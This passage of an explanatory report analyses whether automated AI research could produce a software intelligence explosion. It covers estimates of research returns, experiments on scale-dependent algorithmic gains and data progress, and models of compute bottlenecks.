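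The last figure has a weak basis. The calculation uses a two-year doubling time for the efficiency of SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate by combining another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

In computer vision and reinforcement learning, but not in chess, the Bayesian medians are close to the results of simple division. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the Bayesian estimates started from the assumption that research and efficiency typically grow at a steady exponential rate, and a single average rate isn't enough to test that assumption.

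Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the same approach for language models, measuring research by published papers, and obtained an r of 1.89. They estimated 1.26 for computer vision, while Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r at 1.2, also based on computer vision. Tadepalli compared these figures with a new estimate of 1.07, which uses a pooled efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5 times a year. Half the weight in the pool goes to the falling price of running models. Without one very low figure, which excludes gains that depend on the scale of training, the pooled rate would be 1.08 and r would be about 1.3.

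| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
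| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Analysts disagree about which rows matter most. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because its data are the best, while Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to advanced AI. Both positions are reasonable. Language models are the closest match to advanced AI, but the estimate for them rests on one average rate of progress and a count of papers that omits unpublished work inside companies and ideas that language researchers borrowed from neighbouring fields.

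### Why Eth and Davidson expected higher returns

Eth and Davidson used their judgement to reach a range of 1 to 4 from several estimates. They began with those of Erdil and colleagues and added a rough one for algorithms in general. In a study of many classes of algorithm, the median class had improved by 28% a year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States had both grown by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4, which they said readers should treat with particular caution.

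They then argued that such estimates leave out part of software progress. Their starting figure for language models, a doubling of training efficiency about every eight months, excludes gains from post-training. A separate analysis had found that single post-training methods often improved efficiency more than fivefold in particular domains, and occasionally about a hundredfold. The cost of running language models of equal performance had also been halving about every 3.6 months since November 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

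Eth and Davidson therefore considered a doubling time of eight months too conservative and about four months too aggressive, and chose six months for both training and running models. Doubling every six months multiplies efficiency by 4 each year, which gives an r of 1.6 with research growing at 0.86. Their argument supports a yearly multiple above 3 but below 10.

They also thought that gains from post-training and faster-running models, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms, could raise r by up to a factor of 2. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly add another factor of 2. They counted a capability improvement as a doubling if it raised the AI systems' total intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. Neither factor comes from a measurement. The newer rate of 10 times a year already includes post-training, so using it to get an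 r of 2.68 and then doubling that r for post-training would count the same gains twice.

For comparison, Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Eth and Davidson warn that these estimates may be somewhat too high. If the estimates are roughly right, an r of 2 or 3 for software would not be unusual among fast-moving technologies.

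### Whether the higher figure holds up

The growth rates of efficiency and research should cover the same years, but those used to calculate r for the old rate don't. The rate of 3 times a year describes 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff counts begin in late 2022. If research grew more slowly in the earlier period, the old rate already implied an r above 1.28. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 would correspond, by simple division, to research growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The increase from 1.89 to 2.68 is about 40%, much less than the doubling from changing only the rate of software progress. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on papers and the other on employees, but it suggests that part of the apparent correction comes from mismatched dates.

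The newer rate is closer in date to the staff counts, since most of the evidence for it comes from models released after 2022, but the dates still do not match exactly. Tadepalli acknowledges the same problem in the new estimate of 1.07, which combines staff growth since late 2022 with price data from April 2024 to November 2025.

A second difficulty is that the effects of hiring take time to appear. In Jones's equation, when research growth changes, efficiency growth moves gradually towards its new steady rate. With λ at 0.5 and research growing at 0.86 a year, about half the gap closes every 1.6 years. If AI companies sharply increased their hiring in 2023, simple division would underestimate r until the new researchers had their full effect. In a young field that was already improving unusually fast for the size of its staff, it would overestimate r, as it did for chess. Nobody has a long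 enough record of language-model efficiency to tell which error is larger.

Progress may also have sped up only recently, a possibility Ho raises in a note to the 2026 essay. If r had stayed at 1.28, software progress of 10 times a year would require research to grow about sixfold a year, and staff counts have grown far more slowly. One explanation is that the old rate was too low because it left out post-training, in which case r may have been high all along. Another is that reasoning models brought a burst of easy gains, which would raise r for a few years but would not indicate its later value. The extra progress could also have come from inputs other than staff, such as data or compute spending. Only the first explanation supports using 2.68 as a lasting value.

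The estimate of r also depends on whose research is counted. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, narrow measures of research can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. The 0.86 figure is a narrow measure. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of about 5 at the old rate of software progress and above 10 at the new one. Few analysts would defend such values, since most people in the sector do not work on the most advanced models. But the best models do use ideas from outside the companies that build them, so the right measure of research probably grows somewhat more slowly than those companies' staff, and r could therefore be higher than the central figures.

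The true r could be lower, because experiments need chips as well as people, and companies' spending on compute has grown faster than their staff. If compute has about two thirds of the weight in research input, matching its share of research spending, that input grew by about 1.15 a year. The old rate of software progress then gives an r just below 1, and the new one gives 2.0. Neither figure accounts for the compute part of the input no longer growing if hardware is fixed.

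The difference between training efficiency and running efficiency matters here too, because the threshold's derivation assumes that A measures how efficiently AI researchers run. Epoch AI warns that r = 1 therefore has no exact meaning for some of the fields in which Erdil and colleagues estimated r. If a company uses gains in training efficiency to build a more capable system, the equation does not specify how much extra research that system would do. Much of the evidence for the figure of 10 times a year also concerns catch-up progress, not progress at the frontier.

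### Stretching a model of slow growth

Jones developed the equation for whole economies, where the quantities change slowly. In the United States from 1948 to 2014, research grew by 5.15% a year and total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain) grew by 1.41%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 0.27, far below the estimates for software.

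Even for the economy, the evidence that research drives progress in the way the equation requires is weak. Erdil and colleagues tested whether λ could be zero, which would mean that the measured amount of research had no effect on productivity. They could not reject that possibility at the usual standard of evidence (p = 0.13). Research and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. For chess, where research effort went up and down more, the same test found an effect (p = 0.004). But causation could partly run the other way, since people may put more work into a chess program when improvements look easy to find.

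Language models present the same problem as the economy, because efficiency, staff and compute have all been rising quickly together. It may be possible to estimate the ratio λ/β from such data, but not λ itself. The estimates that each doubling takes 7% or 20% less time than the last therefore depend on an assumed λ of 0.5. If λ were 1, they would be 14% and 35%. A better estimate of the rate of software progress would not remove this uncertainty.

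Automation would also take the equation far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. AI companies' staff has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, whereas automated research could increase the research workforce a thousandfold in a short time. Under the equation, with λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 32 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it 1,000 times as fast. The equation has no upper limit, but real research includes steps that must happen one after another, such as waiting for an experiment to finish before designing the next. A value of λ estimated from small changes in staff could therefore be far too high for such a jump.

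The value of r also cannot stay constant forever. Eth and Davidson expect there to be a limit to the capability that a fixed amount of hardware can support, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. They see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the capability of the first systems that can do all AI research. Training those systems would probably have taken far more computation than a human brain is estimated to use while a person grows up, so there should be room for more efficient learning. On this view, the earlier AI research becomes fully automated, the more likely r is to still be above 1.

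Despite these weaknesses, some relationship of this kind is plausible. Eth and Davidson point to industries from aerospace to solar panels in which costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This resembles efficiency rising by a steady amount with each doubling of cumulative research, although much of the learning in those industries came from making the product. The equation is a sensible starting point for asking whether ideas are getting harder to find faster than efficiency is rising, but it is much less reliable for forecasting how long each doubling would take after automation.

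Eth and Davidson made their own allowance for fixed hardware by halving their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments. They reasoned that growing compute had let researchers run more and larger experiments and had kept opening up new scales of training where easy improvements remained, and that both benefits would largely disappear with hardware fixed. The halving is a judgement, but the result is sensitive to it. Applied to the two figures from staff growth, it turns 1.28 into 0.64 and 2.68 into 1.34, on opposite sides of the threshold.

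## Training experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Eth and Davidson halved their range for r based on a judgment about how much past software progress had depended on growing hardware. Researchers cannot determine this from records of released models, because better methods and larger training runs arrived together. They can separate the two effects experimentally by training models of several sizes with an old method and a new one, then comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same result. If the efficiency gain grows with training compute, the new method is a scale-dependent innovation.

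Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain why language models had apparently become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had implied that figure, but nobody had shown which innovations were responsible.

### Removing innovations from a modern model

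They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to measure how much worse it gets. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the largest version of GPT-2. For each component, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same prediction error, set at a level that a Transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

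| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Newer schedule for adjusting the size of learning steps | under 1.05 |
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Newer training procedure (AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent) | 1.7–1.9 |

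These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Multiplying the separate results predicted that putting the first four old components back at the same time would reduce efficiency by a factor of about 3.4, but when Gundlach and colleagues tried it, the factor was 1.33. Removing one modern component at a time exaggerates its importance because the rest of the model no longer suits the old part that replaces it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. They also found that papers introducing an innovation report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others, so multiplying published gains would overstate progress for both reasons.

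At this small scale, the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave an efficiency gain of 6.3 times, or 7.9 times in a later revision. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size on text from the web, and fitted a curve to the best results for each. In the revised version, the curves are

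Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

L is the prediction error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid. The Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two errors equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, and it grows in proportion to C^0.39 because 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the efficiency gain by about 2.4.

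The measured advantage rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By contrast, a Transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. The improvements to Transformers since 2017 therefore shifted the curve slightly without making it much steeper.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and training text at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from this change using a published scaling law instead of measuring it. Their formula gives only about 1.1 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2 times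 at 10²⁰, but about 9 times at 2 × 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs.

Extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain from all the changes together is about 21,400 times. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for almost 10, and everything else for about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total. Their share is so large because their gains grow with compute, while the other gains stay constant. From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of more than 1,000.

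For 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied, the original calculation gave a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year. The remaining factor of about 3 could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that nobody tested.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest Transformer runs about 10¹⁸, so the headline figure extends the curves by five orders of magnitude or more, to 10²³ FLOP, which is still well below the largest recent training runs. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimate. In the revised version, the estimated gain up to 2023 is 3,360 times, about half the original. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The estimate ranged from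 485 to 35,860 times when the altered curve still had to match the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million times without that requirement.

The fits are precise, with margins of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but only for the models Gundlach and colleagues trained. A differently tuned LSTM might have a different curve. The baseline LSTM had one layer and followed settings from 2017, except that they turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. This lowered one test model's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, while thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, so better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gap. The experiments were also small, taking three days on eight older chips.

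Earlier studies they cite had mixed results. One found that Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids benefited about equally from extra data. Another, on speech models, found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, which matches their own result.

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho treats the result as important evidence but warns against relying on one paper. Scale dependence could change with scale, so a pattern at 10¹⁶ FLOP might weaken or strengthen by 10²³. The claim that some gains grow with compute is much better supported than any particular estimate of their size. In every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the measured gain.

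Their total may also miss some scale dependence. They gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from this design grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but neither study supports a constant gain of 2.

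### The University of Chicago tests

A smaller study at the University of Chicago had reached a similar conclusion some months earlier. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how the team looked at successive versions of GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models to see which innovations developers kept, then tested several of them on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three innovations that the team classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. The team used the literature to estimate the gain from the Transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

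Josephson concluded that compute-dependent advances had produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the team's figures imply a lower share. If the Transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain and other advances gave a 3.5-fold gain, the Transformer's share would be about 65–75%.

The classification is also uncertain, because the team tested innovations at one model size and judged whether their gains grew with scale partly by which models used them. Its definition of "compute-independent" included innovations whose benefits grow with scale, provided they already show some benefit in small models. The Transformer might therefore count as compute-independent, since Gundlach and colleagues found it about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. An automated AI researcher with little compute could discover an innovation that gives a sixfold gain in a tiny model, even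 if its full value appears only in a large one. It would have much more difficulty finding an innovation that has no effect or does harm at small scale.

According to Josephson, Davidson had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were close to frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

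The essay's real-world example is DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1-405B. Several of the innovations behind DeepSeek's efficiency work best at scale. A company with limited hardware can therefore benefit from scale-dependent innovations, but DeepSeek's training run was still far larger than the experiments described here.

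### What fixed training compute would take away

In an example from the sceptical essay on LLM progress, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and discover nothing else, but the Transformer's advantage becomes ten times larger by 2025 because models are larger. Compared with LSTMs, software would appear to improve by about 1.4 times a year for seven years, although the algorithms stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from their fitted curves that a series of ever larger modern Transformers would gain 63% a year on LSTMs. Compared with a slightly simpler kind of Transformer, the gain would stay constant at twofold.

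Estimates of r count efficiency gains that depend on scale as the result of research, but these gains would stop if training compute stopped growing. The estimates are therefore too high for a world with fixed hardware. This training-compute bottleneck would hold even if AI researchers were numerous, capable and free to run as many experiments as they liked.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with what they describe as an extreme case, a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Past that point, even much better algorithms would do nothing until the company had more compute. Real innovations probably fall somewhere between this model and the standard one, in which gains are equal at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues also say that Gundlach and colleagues showed "conclusively" that the standard model is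 wrong. That claim is too strong for frontier models, which nobody has tested in this way.

To roughly estimate the size of the problem, Forethought compared the total 21,400-fold gain with the gain from the same innovations at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 155-fold. At constant compute, software efficiency takes about 13 months to double instead of about 7, and the gain is about half as large on a logarithmic scale. This would roughly halve r, as Eth and Davidson had already done by judgement.

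But the result depends on the level at which compute stays fixed. If developers had used 2 × 10²³ FLOP for every training run since 2012, the same discoveries would have given them the full 21,400-fold gain without any growth in compute. A software intelligence explosion would start with far more compute than that, so a newly discovered scale-dependent innovation would deliver its large-scale gain immediately. Fixed hardware would only stop older innovations from becoming more valuable. It matters how much recent progress came from new discoveries rather than from old ones growing in value, but a comparison with 10¹⁸ FLOP cannot show this.

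Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely, because each increase in compute may make new innovations useful that would have been useless at smaller scales. If an explosion began after training runs had grown to 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that do not work at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how many innovations were available. This is possible, but it is no reason to expect more innovations rather than fewer, so it mainly adds uncertainty.

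In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho considers two ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could find innovations that scale much better than current methods, or a very large number of smaller innovations that work at any scale. Ho suspects both would be hard, since people would otherwise have found such innovations already, but accepts that a large and very capable automated workforce might succeed. After reviewing the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but does not think the bottleneck rules it out.

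### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson agrees that scale dependence lowers r but argues that the effect is probably small. The argument depends on how AI companies measure their progress, and Davidson illustrates it with an example that uses invented numbers.

In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. To measure the efficiency gain, the company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms to work out how much compute those algorithms would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3 times.

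Part of that gain may come from using the new algorithms in a larger run. To measure the gain that would apply if compute were fixed, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, the correction is

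ln 2.5 / ln 3.33 = 0.92 / 1.20 = 0.76

If research grew by the same amount in both calculations, r falls by about a quarter, from 2.68 to about 2.0 or from 1.28 to 0.97. Any original estimate above about 1.3 would stay above the threshold of 1.

Davidson stresses that these numbers have no empirical basis, but the curves from the training experiments suggest how far off they could be. If the new algorithms were as scale-dependent as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, tripling compute would multiply their gain by about 1.5. A 3.3-fold gain at the larger scale would then be about 2.2-fold at the old one, and r would fall by 35%. If the company had increased compute fivefold instead, r would fall by about half. The example therefore looks somewhat optimistic for a year of rapid scaling, although few innovations are likely to be as scale-dependent as the Transformer.

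The effect is modest in the example because the company compares each model with its own methods from a year earlier, so an innovation benefits from only one year of compute growth before it joins the next baseline. An innovation could benefit from many years of growth if 2026 algorithms were compared with those of 2018. Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold annual gains inside AI companies come from comparisons over short periods, but no company has confirmed this.

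The reply applies less directly to public estimates, which come from records of models released by many companies over several years. The estimate for 2012 to 2023 is the most exposed to the problem because it covers the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Most of the higher estimates use models released after 2022. Nearly all of these models are Transformers, and their developers already knew about the Chinchilla result, so the two changes that account for most of the efficiency gain in the experiments probably explain little of the recent progress. Mixture-of-experts designs and reasoning training could still have made recent gains depend on scale. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and that small models trained this way stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured how the efficiency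 gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

AI companies could test Davidson's argument with data they may already have. For each pair of successive models, they would need to publish the scaling curve of the old methods and the performance of the new methods at the old training budget. Training with the new methods at the old budget would take a smaller run than the one that produced the new model. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman also argue for publishing companies' data on these questions.

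### Progress at one small scale

The NanoGPT speedrun offers some public evidence of how software improves without larger training runs. It is an open competition, started in 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the main track, contestants train a model with about 124 million active parameters on a fixed collection of web text until it reaches a prediction error of 3.28, the result of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program that reproduced the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code, training time and a description of what changed.

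Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses the records that human contestants had set by 2026. The compute needed to reach the target had fallen about 30-fold. Almost all of the time saved came from needing fewer operations, and faster use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Changes to the model's architecture were the largest category.

Gundlach converts this to a rate of about 1.6 times a year by treating the 30-fold gain as progress from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, to 2026. Over the two years of the contest, the same gain would be a rate of more than 5 times a year, but contestants could start by adding several years' worth of published ideas that Karpathy's baseline had left out. The lower rate therefore better reflects how fast the field produced those ideas.

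The speedrun's rate is also close to the one Gundlach calculates from the earlier experiments, where a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023 works out to 1.58 times a year. Forethought assigned the same gain to 2017 to 2025, which would make it about 1.9 times a year. The agreement between the speedrun and Gundlach's rate is partly a coincidence, because the switch from LSTMs produced most of the 155-fold gain and happened before the period that the speedrun represents. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun about 6.8 times. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that the speedrun includes tricks that work only for its particular model.

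The gains were about the same in a second contest with a 350-million-parameter target, and only slightly smaller in a test with 1.5 billion parameters. None of the innovations clearly became more valuable with scale. This is unsurprising because the contest fixes the target error, so each improvement reduces the compute used, and an innovation that helps only in larger runs could never set a record. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would instead stay fixed while capability rose.

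People found a 30-fold improvement without training a larger model, which counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck argument. But the improvement was slow, at 1.6 times a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of that rate, 0.48, by the growth of AI companies' research staff, 0.86, would give an r of about 0.55. This only suggests how low r could be, because hardly any of those researchers were trying to improve tiny models and the contest allowed no improvements in data.

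### Better data as the main source of gains

Data may be the largest omission. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a large effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pre-training and post-training, and both depend heavily on the right data. On this view, developers have needed less compute mainly because they replaced raw web text with data they carefully selected, bought or generated with AI systems.

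Companies' spending fits this explanation. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. Synthetic data, like distillation, can greatly reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Ho adds that capabilities improved a lot in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than old innovations becoming more valuable with scale.

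A direct experiment supports the same view for pre-training. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined model recipes from GPT-2 to the much newer OLMo-2 with datasets from different years. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select text that would improve a model. Changing the data mattered more than changing the model, but the essay calls it naive to conclude that the work on models between 2019 and 2024 was unimportant.

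Estimates of data's contribution vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of about 8 from data, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of hardware and 6 from cheaper hardware. These are rough guesses. Gundlach estimates that newer data reduced the text needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on model size. Including a tenfold gain from data would raise the speedrun's total gain from 30-fold to 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. But Gundlach attributes much of the gain from data to using it better. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same small collection, while later developers used fresh text and knew how much they needed. The gain from data quality alone may be only twofold to fourfold.

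Gundlach and colleagues' experiments measured how well models predicted text from the dataset they trained on. This test is poor at detecting the benefit of better data, which shows up more in answers to science or mathematics questions. Scale dependence could therefore explain much of the 22,000-fold gain in text prediction up to 2023, while better data explains much of the more recent progress on benchmarks. If so, the two explanations are compatible, because they account for different measurements.

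If data is the main source of current gains, fixed training compute would be less of an obstacle, because automated researchers could write new problems, build practice environments for reinforcement learning and select better text without larger training runs. Ho suggests that better practice environments alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion, though it is unclear how far this could go. Some data gains may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at small scale but became worse than training on all the data as scale increased.

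Past data progress also used resources that automated research might not be able to supply. People wrote much of the best training data, and spending on it has grown alongside research staff. An estimate of r that counts only researchers as an input therefore attributes to them some progress that came from the people who wrote the data.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI systems would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The objection is most serious for work outside AI companies. AI research takes place largely on computers and produces many results that software can score, so AI systems could generate much of their own practice material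 for it. They would still need compute to attempt the problems and check the answers, and this compute would come from the same fixed stock of chips.

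## Why scarce experiment compute could cap research, in theory

AI researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a training method will help. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Research therefore needs both ideas, which come from people or AI systems, and experiment compute to test them.

Research effort and experiment compute can partly replace each other. Researchers who think harder can discard weak ideas before testing them, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Researchers with plenty of chips can rely more on trial and error, for example by having a program search through hundreds of model designs. A software intelligence explosion would replace compute with research effort to a much greater extent than any company has.

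### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe such exchanges with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, which they normally use for labour and physical capital. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (a · L^ρ + (1−a) · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of research labour and K is the amount of experiment compute. All three are multiples of their present values, so L = K = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters at that starting point. If a is 0.5, adding 1% more labour makes progress about 0.5% faster.

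The exponent ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ), so when ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output.

The limit comes from the term L^ρ. Suppose compute stays at K = 1, a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. Y therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. With ρ at −0.5, Y approaches 0.5^(−2), which is 4, so even unlimited research labour would make progress no more than four times as fast.

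The table gives the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

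The last row is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the formula becomes Y = L^a · K^(1−a). The pace of research has no ceiling in this case, but each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before. With a at 0.5, four times the original labour doubles the pace, and sixteen times the original labour quadruples it.

The rows differ by less than a factor of 1.5 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of about 80 with 100,000 times. Data from companies whose workforce has grown tenfold could therefore fit any of these values of ρ fairly well and still leave the outcome of an explosion almost completely uncertain.

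### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the production function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries affect later research. It suggests putting the production function inside an equation for the growth of ideas, such as Jones's.

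Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume, as in the derivation of the threshold for r, that AI does all the research on fixed hardware and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. But in their model, the production function determines how much research effort, F, the additional researchers contribute.

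If ρ is above 0, labour can eventually make up for the lack of compute, and acceleration still requires r > 1. If ρ is 0, F grows only as fast as A^a, so acceleration requires a · r > 1. If ρ is negative, F reaches its ceiling, and from then on progress slows unless ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below zero). Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because an unchanging human staff could then produce an explosion without any automation.

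Even the Cobb-Douglas case is a serious obstacle. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) puts compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, which would make labour's weight, *a*, about one third. That cuts *r* to a third of its value and brings all of the paper's estimates below 1, with the language-model figure dropping from 1.89 to about 0.6. When research input is measured as a mix of staff and compute, software progress of 10 times a year gives an *r* of 2.0, which the same correction reduces to about 0.7. If labour and compute had equal weight, the result would be 1.0, which is the threshold.

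Progress can accelerate at first even if ρ is negative. Labour's influence on the pace starts at a and declines as labour becomes abundant, and progress speeds up as long as that influence is greater than 1/r. If a is 0.5 and r is 2.68, the high estimate, acceleration would end after efficiency had grown about 13-fold with ρ at −0.2, or less than fourfold with ρ at −0.4. Progress would continue after that, but ever more slowly.

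All these results hold experiment compute constant in the formula, but better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears and the condition is again r > 1. Much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks is about whether it is reasonable to assume that useful experiments increase with efficiency in this way.

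### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

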